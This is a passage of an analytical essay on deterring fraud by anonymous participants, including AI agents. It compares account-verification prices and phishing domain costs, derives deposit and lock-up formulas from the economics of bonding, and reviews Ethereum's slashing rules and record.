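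| Where the account is registered or used | Average price | Largest gain deterred if the platform catches 1 offence in 2 | If it catches 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | 4 cents | 0.08 cents |
| X, all countries | $0.10 | 5 cents | 0.1 cents |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | 13 cents | 0.26 cents |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | 51 cents | 1 cent |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $1.62 | 3.2 cents |
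| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $2.47 | 4.9 cents |

These amounts are tiny, but so are the gains from some kinds of abuse. COTSI cites a NATO-affiliated study from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments. Sellers therefore earned about a tenth of a cent per like and about five cents per comment. If an account costs ten cents, a platform could make fake likes unprofitable by catching one in 100, but it would have to catch half of fake comments. At the Japanese price, catching about one comment in 100 would be enough. Such sellers are still in business, which suggests that their accounts usually last long enough to earn back their price.

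A working account costs more than a single verification because some registration attempts fail. When the researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. If a verification costs 26 cents and one attempt in five succeeds, each working account costs $1.30. A platform can therefore raise c by getting better at rejecting suspicious registrations, without charging anybody.

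### Why the prices differ

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo identification. This is plausible, but these countries differ from Russia in many other ways. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind much of this market. The index should show whether the law raises prices.

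Prices also vary between platforms within one country. A verification with an American number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told Reuters that messaging apps may cost more because they vet registrations more strictly.

Demand also affects prices. The researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but they found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Users of the messaging apps can see each other's phone numbers, so someone trying to influence voters needs local numbers there but can use a Facebook account from any country.

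For a platform of the second kind, c is thus the lowest price in any country from which it accepts registrations. Strict SIM rules in Japan do little to protect Japanese Facebook users if an account registered in Russia for a few cents can reach them. Showing an account's country of origin would help, although the Cambridge team warns that sellers already offer ways around such labels.

### When a fee is enough

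Domain names, the addresses of websites, show how offenders respond to a fee when a single offence can earn far more than a fake comment. Criminals buy them for phishing, which is tricking people into entering passwords on a fake website. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,500 names phishers had registered. A price one dollar lower was associated with 6.6% more malicious registrations, and a one-dollar promotional discount with 49% more. Phishers paid $4.71 per name on average and harmless buyers $8.62, according to *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system and funded the research.

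Phishers do look for low prices, then, but ICANN stresses that these are correlations. The study compares sellers with one another, so part of the effect must come from criminals choosing the cheapest one. We can't tell from it how much phishing would remain if every seller charged more. Nosyk and colleagues mention earlier research on Chinese addresses ending in .cn, where the minimum price rose from about 15 cents to $10 and the registry tightened its requirements. Spammers moved to other endings, so the changes helped .cn but perhaps nobody else.

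Phishers also kept buying names even though registrars shut the malicious ones down, on average, about an hour after they appeared on a blocklist. Differences in shutdown speed had almost no effect on how many names phishers registered. An hour can be long enough to steal valuable passwords. A few of the names cost more than $50, and Nosyk and colleagues suspect that price matters less to criminals with plenty of stolen credit cards. Computational puzzles have the same weakness when attackers solve them on other people's computers.

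A fee works best against offences that each earn little and so need many names, such as fake likes or false ratings, including ratings of AI agents. The offender pays again each time the system removes a name, and a price of a few dollars can wipe out the profit. Honest users pay only once, or not at all if the system accepts something they already own as the fee.

A large theft takes only one name, so the fee for a single name has to be high enough to deter it. In the running example, with half of all cheats caught, that fee is at least 200, about 40 times the average Japanese price. Anyone for whom membership is worth less than 200 would stay out. The system also can't raise the fee above what an identity is worth, because no honest participant would pay more than that. If identities are worth 500, a fee can deter gains of at most 250, however the system spends the money. A deposit can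 deter larger gains, because honest participants expect to get it back.

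## How large must a deposit be, and how long must it stay locked?

When a new name is free and worth as much as an old one, a cheat has only its deposit to lose, and the deterrence condition reduces to

B ≥ g/p

Deterring a theft of 100 takes a deposit of 200 if the system has an even chance of proving the theft, but 1,000 if it proves only one theft in ten. If the thief would also lose a valuable good record, the deposit can be smaller by the value of that loss.

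The idea goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, who considered how to stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, notes for a course at MIT, sets out the reasoning. An officer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. An officer who accepts a bribe g keeps both the bribe and the job with probability 1 − p, and otherwise loses both and earns v. Honesty pays exactly as well as corruption when

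w − v = g × (1 − p)/p

The job must therefore pay more than the officer could earn elsewhere. To avoid overpaying, Becker and Stigler suggested charging officers this premium up front for the job, which honest officers then recover through their wages. If the bribe is 100 and the chance of detection is 50%, the price is 100. This is half the deposit calculated above, because a detected officer also loses the bribe. An online thief has usually moved the money by the time anyone notices, so the larger deposit, g/p, is safer.

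In this model, audits cost money but raising the price of the job costs society nothing, so the cheapest policy is to audit very few officers and charge an enormous sum for each job. But, as Olken notes, the more officers have paid for their jobs, the more the state gains by dismissing them without cause.

In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why private employers don't follow this policy either. In their model, a worker caught shirking forfeits a bond and immediately finds another job at the same wage, which puts the worker in the same position as a whitewasher. The employer's best policy is to spend nothing on monitoring and demand a bond of at least g/p. Yet American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, about 7% of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and hardly any employer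 asked for a bond. Something must limit the use of deposits, and several of the limits the researchers considered also apply online.

### Money in place of a known identity

Firms that rent out bicycles, cars and video cassettes do rely on deposits. Dickens and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a rental firm would find it hard to turn away a customer who had damaged something before. Landlords, who can more credibly threaten a tenant with losing the flat, rely less on deposits. The rental firm doesn't need to identify the customer, find them again or take them to court, because it already has the money.

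Legal penalties work poorly against offenders whom nobody can find or who cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for keeping these two problems apart, since economists had often treated them as one. A deposit deals with both, up to the amount posted, but somebody still has to detect the offence and link it to the identity that posted the money.

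*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses offenders who cannot pay for the harm they cause. A court can take only what a person has, so someone with $30,000 would lose no more for causing $100,000 of harm than for causing $30,000. Such people take on activities that are not worth the risk, and they take too little care. In Shavell's model, people with few enough assets take no care at all if they are liable for every accident they cause.

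An operator of AI agents can put itself in this position on purpose by moving each agent's earnings out of reach every evening. A deposit prevents this because someone else holds it, but requiring operators to own a minimum amount does not if they keep control of the money.

### Proof, and who judges it

The p in the formula is the chance that the system proves the offence and takes the deposit, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody checks. In an experiment in Indonesia that Olken describes, the government raised the chance of an audit of village road projects from 4% to 100%, but the share of spending that went missing only fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Deposits will have the same problem with offences that are hard to prove, such as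 careless work by an AI agent. They suit offences that leave clear evidence, such as the contradictory signed votes that cause much of the slashing (automatic forfeiture of deposits) on blockchains.

Mistaken forfeitures make a deposit less effective as well as less fair. If the system wrongly takes an honest operator's deposit with probability e, honesty also carries an expected loss, and the condition becomes

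(p − e) × B ≥ g

If the chance of catching a theft (p) is 0.5 and the chance of wrongly punishing an honest operator (e) is 0.05, the deposit needed to deter a theft of 100 rises from 200, the amount needed without errors, to 222. If p is 0.1 and e is unchanged, the deposit doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, and an honest operator can expect to lose 100, as much as a thief would gain. A huge deposit therefore cannot make up for very weak detection unless mistakes are even rarer. Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer with a test that never accuses the innocent could rely on that test alone, however rarely it catches anyone.

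Dickens and colleagues show that giving forfeited deposits to charity isn't enough to prevent abuse. An employer would no longer gain money by falsely accusing a worker, but could still threaten to have the worker's bond forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. A marketplace could use the same threat against a seller who wanted to leave for a competitor. A deposit scheme therefore needs either a judge with nothing to gain from the threat or a rule precise enough for a program to apply.

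Dickens and colleagues doubt that dishonest employers are the main reason bonds are scarce. If they were, large firms with reputations to protect could demand bigger bonds and pay lower wages, but large firms pay higher wages. Dickens and colleagues think the law and morale matter more. English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the loss from a broken contract, and a bond of g/p exceeds that loss whenever detection is imperfect and the thief gains what the victim loses. Workers may also resent a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust and work less hard.

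Both limits look weaker for AI agents on a blockchain. Software has no morale to damage in the usual sense, and a program that holds a deposit can confiscate it without a court order. An operator willing to identify itself might still sue to get the money back.

### How long the money must stay locked

An operator who steals and then withdraws the deposit before the evidence arrives loses nothing, so the lock-up must start after the operator's last job and exceed the usual delay in detection. Because some offences are discovered very late, p must now be the probability that an offence is proved before the system releases the deposit, which increases with the length of the lock-up.

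Suppose a system proves 25% of thefts within a week, 45% within 30 days and 50% within a year, and never proves the rest. The table shows the deposit needed to deter an operator from stealing 100 on its last day, and what that deposit costs an honest operator that could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money.

| Lock-up | Chance of proof in time | Deposit needed | Cost to an operator that works for a year | Cost to an agent that works for one day |
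|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25% | 400 | 20.4 | 0.44 |
| 30 days | 45% | 222 | 12.0 | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 50% | 200 | 20.0 | 10.03 |

The operator that works for a year does best with the 30-day lock-up, because the deposit is much smaller than with the 7-day one and the extra weeks are short compared with a year. The one-day agent does best with a short lock-up, even though it must deposit 400, because a one-year lock-up would tie up its money all that time in return for one day's work.

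An operator that starts a new one-day agent every day, each with its own deposit, would have 31 deposits totaling almost 6,900 locked at any time under the 30-day rule. It would prefer to post a single deposit for all its agents.

### Why a fixed sum fails

Suppose an operator posts a deposit of 200, which is enough to deter one theft of 100 when the chance of proving it is 50%, and then takes on ten jobs worth 100 each at once. If it steals from all ten customers, it gains 1,000 and loses only the 200 deposit even if the system proves every theft, for a net gain of 800. Stealing from one customer already puts the whole deposit at risk, so stealing from the other nine doesn't increase the most it can lose.

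The deposit required depends on whether the thefts are detected together or separately. If a single investigation has even odds of uncovering all ten thefts or none, the operator must post 2,000. If the system checks each job separately, with the same odds, and takes the whole deposit for any proven theft, the operator escapes only once in 1,024 attempts, so about 1,001 is enough.

Taking the whole bond for any offence leaves no extra penalty for a worse one, a problem Dickens and colleagues recall from earlier work on crime. If the penalty for stealing $10 is death, a thief risks nothing more by stealing $10,000. An employer can avoid this by taking a larger share of the bond for more serious offences, but the whole bond must then be large enough to deter the worst one.

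A marketplace can either limit the total value of the jobs a deposit covers or raise the deposit as an operator takes on more work. Either way, it has to keep counting finished jobs for as long as a theft might still be discovered. If thefts take 30 days to discover, an operator that handles 100 jobs a day could steal on 3,000 jobs before the first complaint.

### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

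Gatta and colleagues tie the deposit to the value an agent handles, in a model meant for AI agents such as those registered under the Ethereum standard ERC-8004. An agent's reputation has a level F (how well customers rate it) and a maturity M (how much evidence supports the rating), both from 0 to 1. In the paper's numerical experiments, the volume of business v is the square root of F × M. An agent with a rating of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.09 handles 27% of the maximum volume, while one with the same rating and a maturity of 0.81 handles 81%.

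In each period of the model, the agent either works honestly or steals. An honest agent earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality. Better work improves its rating, which brings more business later. A thief takes a share of the money entrusted to it, forfeits its stake and, in the main version, starts again with almost no record. A better reputation therefore raises both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

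To see how large a stake would remove the temptation, the researchers first ignore the future and compare what theft and honesty earn in a single period. For the agent with the most business, the two are equal when the stake, as a share of the value handled, is

[θ − f − κ_R/v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

As before, θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent could steal, and κ_R is the cost of re-entering the market. The other symbols are new:

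- f is the fee for honest work, as a share of the value handled;
- v(1,1) is the business of an agent whose rating and maturity are both 1;
- a is what it costs the agent per period to have one unit of money locked up.

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a = 0.02 and free re-entry, the threshold is 0.45/0.98, or about 46%. An agent entrusted with 1,000 would post a stake of 459. If it stole 500 and lost the stake, it would come out 41 ahead. If it worked honestly, it would earn a fee of 50 and pay 9 for having its money locked up, which also puts it 41 ahead.

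The formula leaves out what honest agents spend on quality, so an agent that does costly work would need a somewhat larger stake. It also assumes that a thief always loses the stake. If the system proved only half of thefts, the denominator would be 0.5 − a, and the stake would have to be about 94% of the value handled. If it proved fewer than 47% of thefts, the stake would have to exceed that value.

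#### How much the future is worth

On the other hand, the single-period rule ignores the future fees a thief gives up. Gatta and colleagues account for them with a discount factor β, the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. An honest agent that earns 50 per period has a stream of fees worth 50/(1 − β). This comes to 1,000 if β is 0.95, which is twice what the agent could steal in the example above, and 250 if β is 0.8, which is half what it could steal.

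This comparison also determines whether success makes an agent more or less trustworthy, at least when reputations change very slowly. Without a stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β) and shrinks if θ is smaller. An agent that expects plenty of future business therefore becomes safer as it succeeds, while an impatient one becomes more dangerous.

Under the paper's formulas for this slow case, taking future periods into account greatly reduces the stake needed. In one experiment, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, a is 0.03, β is 0.9 and re-entry costs 5% of the maximum volume. Without a stake, theft is profitable for any agent that handles more than about 45% of the maximum. A stake of about 8% of the value handled is enough to deter them all, whereas the single-period rule would require 61%.

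The 8% figure depends on a thief never rebuilding its record. In the limit behind the formulas, the record stays at its starting level forever, so the thief handles 1% of the maximum volume from then on. In the experiment, ratings move by 0.1% of the remaining distance per period, and even with perfect feedback a thief would need about 680 periods to get halfway to the top rating. If ratings moved by 20% of the remaining distance per period, it would need about three. The 61% figure is roughly what a market would need if a thief could regain its old business at once, since its future would then be the same whether it stole or not. For agents that can rebuild a record within days, I expect the right figure to be much closer to 61% than to 8%.

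The pattern also fails when ratings change quickly. In those experiments, the temptation to steal rose with reputation over some ranges and fell over others. Larger stakes and greater patience had a more consistent effect, usually shrinking the range of reputations at which theft was profitable.

In the experiments, theft was generally more attractive to a thief that kept its name and took a bad rating than to one that had to start again. If each rating moves the average by 10%, a thief with a rating of 0.9 falls only to 0.81 and keeps all its maturity. A proven theft therefore has to count for much more than one bad review, or the thief will have no need for a new name.

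### What a stake costs honest agents

An honest agent pays a on each unit of its stake in every period, for a discounted total of a/(1 − β) per unit, while a thief loses the unit once. If β is 0.95 and a is 0.075, a stake of 100 costs an honest agent 150 in the long run, more than the thief forfeits. Raising the stake can then make theft relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that in the slow case, raising the stake never leads an honest agent to steal, provided that a is smaller than the fee f. They leave open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest work is no longer profitable.

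Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In the 46% example, the cost of the stake cuts an agent's earnings on 1,000 of business from 50 to about 41. Attracting more customers is then worth less, so the agent has less reason to spend money on pleasing them. The researchers prove that a larger stake never raises quality, but they don't prove how far it lowers it. They recommend the smallest stake that still deters theft.

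Paying interest on deposits reduces both problems without weakening the threat, because a thief still loses the principal. Gatta and colleagues also suggest stakes in tokens that are hard to sell, since their owners give up little by locking them away. That seems riskier, because an owner who could never sell a token would also lose little by forfeiting it.

Even a deposit that pays no interest costs an operator much less than a fee of the same size. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up 200 costs 10 a year, so it would take 20 years to cost as much as an entry fee of 200. But the operator must have the 200 to begin with, and paying interest on deposits does not help an operator that lacks the money.

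### Honest operators who cannot afford a deposit

Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but, because accidents are rare, causes about $100,000 of harm on average. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant should be allowed to, but a rule requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some of these people.

Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a person could cause. People whose assets fall just short of that harm have nearly as much to lose as they could destroy, so they behave almost as well as they should, and excluding them loses the good they would have done. By the same reasoning, a deposit of g/p may deter every theft and still be too high, if it keeps out honest operators whose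 work is worth more than the thefts it prevents. Proposals to require capital from AI agents that are legal entities face the same trade-off.

Insurance is one way to let such people in. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but this person expects to pay only $1,000 because they can't pay more than they have. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which makes the person think harder about whether the activity is worthwhile. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

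This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium, and the insurance removes much of their reason to take care. Paying the premium also leaves them with less to lose. Shavell finds that in this case a plain asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance.

Insurance works especially badly against theft by an anonymous operator. A policy can repay the customers, but the operator keeps what it stole. The insurer could charge the operator more the following year, but by then the operator may have returned under a new identity.

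A surety is closer to a deposit. It is a company that promises to pay if the operator does not, and then recovers the money from the operator. Suppose a surety guarantees 200 for 3% a year. The operator pays 6 a year instead of putting up 200, and the marketplace only has to trust the surety. But if the surety can't recover the 200, a thief loses only the fee. A careful surety will therefore want either collateral, which again excludes operators without money, or proof of who the operator is.

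## What have proof-of-stake blockchains shown about deposits?

Public blockchains let strangers take part without giving a name, so they have had to make deposits work without sureties or courts. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators lock up some of the network's own currency and vote on which blocks (batches of transactions) to add. A validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the amount it has locked up. If a validator breaks certain rules, the network takes part or all of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake network, launched its proof-of-stake system in December 2020 and has used it to decide the order of transactions since September 2022.

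The first proof-of-stake currencies gave votes to people who held coins but took nothing from them for voting dishonestly. *Slasher* (Buterin, 2014) describes an attack in which a buyer pays a shop, waits for the goods, and then promotes a rival history in which the same coins went back to the buyer. Under proof of work, the people who produce blocks must choose which history to devote their computing power to. Under proof of stake, the coins exist in both histories, so their owners can sign both and collect rewards whichever one wins. Someone with a large holding might refuse to protect the currency's value, but a small holder's vote hardly affects the outcome. Banning keys used to sign both histories would not help, because their owners could move the coins to new keys.

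### From lost rewards to lost deposits

Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed paying about 64 randomly chosen coin holders to sign each block, but withholding the payment for about 1,000 blocks, or a little over eight hours. If anyone published two signatures by the same holder on rival blocks during that time, the network would cancel that holder's payment and give 33% of it to the finder.

The scheme works only if both histories have the same signers. If each had its own lottery, someone with 0.1% of the coins would win the same block in both histories only once in a million times. That person could stay silent then and support both histories the rest of the time. Buterin's lottery therefore used information from about 2,000 blocks earlier, when the two histories were almost certainly still the same.

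Under Slasher, a holder who signed twice lost only the payment for one signature, so any larger bribe was worth taking. A deposit can put far more at risk. The first chapter of the Ethereum Foundation's (2016) history of Casper, the design Ethereum eventually adopted, covers both Slasher and security deposits.

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a system in which validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Each vote links a source, an earlier checkpoint that the validator treats as settled, to a later target. A checkpoint counts as settled once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for a link to it from another settled checkpoint. It becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have also voted for a link from it to the next checkpoint. A validator breaks the rules if it votes for two different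 targets at the same height, or if one of its votes has an earlier source and a later target than another.

Casper guarantees that if two conflicting checkpoints both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake have broken one of these rules, and their signatures prove it. Suppose there are 100 units of stake. One history makes checkpoint 5 final through votes that link 5 to 6, and a rival history makes a checkpoint at height 9 final. If the rival has a different settled checkpoint at height 5 or 6, at least 67 units voted for each of two targets at the same height, so at least 34 voted for both. If it has none, its votes must have skipped both heights, for example by linking 4 to 7. At least 34 units then signed both the link from 5 to 6 and the link from 4 to 7, and the second surrounds the first. A validator that follows the rules never signs either kind of pair, so nobody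 can produce false evidence against it without its key.

### What Ethereum takes, and when

Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a 2025 upgrade, sets the current penalties. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots. Besides the two voting offences in Casper, it slashes validators for proposing two different blocks for the same slot. The evidence is always a pair of conflicting messages with the same validator's signature. Once another validator includes the pair in a block, the punishment runs as follows for a deposit of 32 ETH, the minimum:

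- Ethereum immediately takes 1/4,096 of the deposit, about 0.0078 ETH, and starts removing the validator.
- About 18 days later, it takes a second penalty that depends on how much other stake it has slashed in the 18 days before and after the offender's own slashing.
- About 36 days after the slashing, the operator can withdraw what is left. Until then, the validator also pays the small penalties that Ethereum charges for missing votes, whether or not it votes.

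The second penalty is

B × min(3S, T) / T

where B is the validator's deposit, S is the total stake slashed in the 36-day window, and T is all the stake in the network. If T is 30 million ETH and nobody else offends, a validator with 32 ETH loses 32 × 96/30,000,000, or about 0.0001 ETH. The penalties for missed votes come to about 0.06 ETH, by a formula in eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide by Benjamin Edgington. The operator therefore loses about 0.07 ETH in all, or 0.2% of the deposit. At $2,700 per ETH, roughly the price in autumn 2026, that is about $185 out of $86,000.

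If validators holding a third of all stake offend together, 3S equals T and the second penalty takes their entire stake. They would lose 10 million ETH, worth about $27 billion.

| Stake slashed in the same window, out of 30 million ETH | Share of each deposit taken by the second penalty | Loss per 32 ETH | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ETH (one validator) | 0.0003% | 0.0001 ETH | 0.0001 ETH |
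| 1,280 ETH (40 validators) | 0.01% | 0.004 ETH | 0.16 ETH |
| 300,000 ETH (1%) | 3% | 0.96 ETH | 9,000 ETH |
| 3 million ETH (10%) | 30% | 9.6 ETH | 900,000 ETH |
| 10 million ETH (one third) | 100% | 32 ETH | 10 million ETH |

One double vote does no damage by itself, but conflicting votes by a third of the stake can split the network, so the penalty increases roughly with the danger. An attacker also gains nothing by spreading stake over thousands of keys, because S includes the stake behind all of them. But the penalty doesn't depend on intent. If a fault in popular software made 10% of validators vote twice, each would lose 30% of its deposit, just as in a deliberate attack.

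The penalty does not depend on what the offender gains. Someone who profits from one double signature loses as little as someone who signs twice by mistake. An operator with several validators may be able to reduce this loss, because the initial penalty and the reward for reporting an offence are both 1/4,096 of the offender's deposit. Under the current code, the reward goes to the validator that proposes the block containing the evidence. If the offender also runs that validator, they get the whole initial penalty back, but not the penalties for missed votes.

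### Who has lost a deposit

Ethereum has slashed very few validators. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* put the total at 414 by February 2024, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put it at 525 by September 2025. By mid-2026, *Slashings*, a page from the validator-tracking company Rated, listed 573 keys slashed in 151 events. About a million validators were active for much of this period.

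Almost all of these cases appear to be accidents. Consensys, which runs validators itself, knew of no deliberate offence among the first 414. Edgington knows of one, in which a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialised builders to validators. As far as he can tell, in every other case an operator ran the same key on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed. The two machines receive slightly different information, so they sign different votes.

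On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a company that runs validators for customers. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ankr had mistakenly started a second copy of the validators during maintenance. Ankr shut down the affected operators within half an hour of the first alarm, but the two copies' conflicting votes were already public. In February 2021, a technical problem cost 75 validators run by the company Staked about 18 ETH, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021).

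These operators did sign contradictory messages, so the network applied its rule correctly. Edgington notes that Ethereum's designers wanted the rule about conflicting blocks to discourage operators from running a main and a backup machine at the same time. But the penalty has mostly hit people who had nothing to gain from the offence. Edgington argues that Ethereum should abolish the initial part of the penalty because it has only punished small operators for poor configuration.

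Ethereum has since cut the immediate loss sharply. On a 32 ETH deposit, it was 0.25 ETH at launch, then rose to 0.5 and 1 ETH before falling to 0.0078 ETH in 2025, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The 2025 upgrade that lowered the loss also let operators merge many validators into one with a deposit of up to 2,048 ETH. At the earlier rate of 1/32, which *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* examines, a single mistake by a validator with the maximum deposit would have cost 64 ETH, compared with 0.5 ETH now.

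#### How good is detection?

The network seems to catch nearly all conflicting signatures, usually quickly. Of the offences it punished up to May 2023, it identified 81% within ten slots, or two minutes. That figure leaves out any offences it missed. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) reported that more than 75% of offences had gone unpunished, which would have put p in the deterrence condition below one quarter. It used data from Beaconcha.in, a popular website for looking up Ethereum's records, and *Don't Trust, Verify* later traced all the apparent escapes to errors in how the website handled unusual cases.

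#### Has slashing deterred anyone?

We cannot tell from the record how many attacks slashing has prevented. Nobody has made two conflicting checkpoints final on Ethereum, but even without slashing, large holders would avoid an attack that might destroy the value of their coins. Solana, another large proof-of-stake network, has never slashed a validator, according to Helius, which provides services for it. After an attack, Solana's users would have to agree to restart the network without the attacker's stake. Solana's experience suggests that a network can go years without a successful attack even if it has no automatic forfeiture.

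Ethereum has also never imposed its most severe penalty. The 573 validators on Rated's list held about 18,000 ETH in total, at 32 ETH each. Even if they had all offended in the same month, the second penalty would have taken only about 0.2% of each deposit. Ethereum has therefore tested its method of finding double signers many times, but it has not tested whether it can confiscate a third of all stake while the network is splitting.

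### Leaving before the evidence arrives

Ethereum limits how fast stake can leave, so that attackers cannot withdraw their deposits before being slashed. At most 256 ETH can exit per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day. Each departing validator then waits at least another 27 hours, during which Ethereum can still slash it. When there is no queue, one validator can leave in little more than a day. If 30 million ETH is staked, a group with the third needed to reverse a final checkpoint would take about 174 days to leave.

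Honest operators wait in the same exit queue. In October 2026 it grew to more than $2 billion after MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, began withdrawing stake as a precaution (Thompson, 2026, *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*). At $2,700 per ETH, a queue of that size takes about 13 days to clear. Operators therefore can't know in advance how long they will wait for their money.

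No fixed delay on withdrawals protects against validators who left long ago, because they still have their old keys. Suppose validators with 70 of 100 units of stake vote honestly in January and withdraw their deposits in March. In June they sign a second history that branches off in January. Both histories have enough signatures to be final, and the same keys have plainly signed conflicting votes, but the network has no deposits left to take. An outside attacker could do the same by buying the old keys, which their owners no longer need and might sell cheaply.

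Buterin and Griffith's defence depends on clients, the programs people use to read the blockchain. A client that has been online since January already has the original checkpoints and won't replace them. But a client that was last online in December, or is joining for the first time, can't determine from the signatures which history came first. Its user must get a recent checkpoint from a trusted source, such as a friend, a software developer or a website. Ethereum's developers call this reliance on outside information "weak subjectivity".

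Signatures can prove that a validator cheated, but not that its deposit still exists. A customer of an AI agent would likewise need up-to-date information about the agent's deposit.

### Punishing attackers without punishing everyone

Budish and colleagues asked when a network can make an attack costly for the attacker alone. The attack is a consistency violation, in which honest participants accept conflicting histories.

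Bitcoin, which uses proof of work, has no deposits to confiscate. An attack might lower its price, although Budish and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. Bitcoin's users could also change the puzzle that its specialised machines solve, which would make an attacker's machines worthless. Either would hurt honest owners just as much. If neither happens, an attacker pays only for the use of its machines during the attack. For example, if all miners together earn 100 per block and an attacker needs up to twice their resources for ten blocks, the attack costs at most 2,000, even if the machines are worth millions. Confiscating a deposit makes the attacker lose the capital itself, rather than only pay to use it for a short time.

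The paper calls a network "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it meets two requirements while the market prices of coins and machines stay the same. Honest participants must always be able to recover their investment, and after any consistency violation, the attackers must eventually be unable to recover all of theirs. Whether a network can meet both requirements depends on how reliably messages arrive and whether honest participants stay online.

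| How messages travel | Honest participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a known time limit | May go offline | Impossible if attackers can hold half of the resources |
| With delays of unknown length | Always online if they hold stake | Impossible if attackers can hold a third |
| Within a known time limit | Always online if they hold stake | Possible if attackers hold less than two-thirds |

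For the first result, suppose two groups have equal resources, and one secretly writes its own history as if the other had gone offline. A network that tolerates absences has to let each group carry on alone. When the secretive group publishes its history, a newcomer sees two equally well-supported versions and can't tell which group was hiding. Any rule that punished the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed. This rules out targeted punishment in Bitcoin and in proof-of-stake networks that simply follow the longest chain.

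The second result involves three equal groups, X, Y and Z. X and Z are honest but cannot reach each other, and Y can talk to both. Y behaves towards each honest group as if it had never heard from the other. Each honest group must eventually proceed with Y's support, so they accept conflicting histories. If messages between X and Z take long enough, Y can sell its stake before anyone compares the two histories, and it then loses nothing even if the currency later collapses.

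To get the third result, Budish and colleagues designed a protocol and proved that it works. It locks stake for longer than honest participants could need to contact each other in an emergency, by telephone if necessary, which might take days or weeks. It uses three rounds of voting per block because evidence of misbehavior may not reach everyone in time with the usual two. Honest participants then use a separate, much slower procedure to agree on a new starting point in which the offenders have lost their stake.

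The protocol always takes at least a third of all stake after an attack, but it can't guarantee more, because an attacker who holds more than a third needs to misuse only a third. An attacker with 40% of the stake could keep one-sixth of its holding, and one with 60% could keep four-ninths. The protocol can punish attackers with up to two-thirds of the stake. The network can raise that limit to 80% if it accepts that anyone with 20% of the stake can halt it.

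Ethereum resembles this protocol but uses a different voting procedure, so the proof doesn't cover it directly. The results still explain some of its features. When the network can't reach agreement, Ethereum gradually takes stake from validators that are offline. This gives honest validators a reason to stay online, as the third result assumes they do. Ethereum also limits withdrawals, which supports the other assumption by keeping most of the attackers' stake in place until honest users can respond. If validators holding a third of 30 million staked ETH took part in an attack and honest users needed a week to respond, the attackers could withdraw at most about 3% of their stake before then.

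### Beyond double signing

A program can identify double signing without knowing what the validator intended or whom it harmed. Most failures, even on Ethereum, are more ambiguous. A validator that misses a vote may be sabotaging the network or may have lost its internet connection, so Ethereum imposes a small penalty instead of slashing it. Budish and colleagues limit their analysis to conflicting histories partly because outsiders can't always tell a deliberate stoppage from a network fault.

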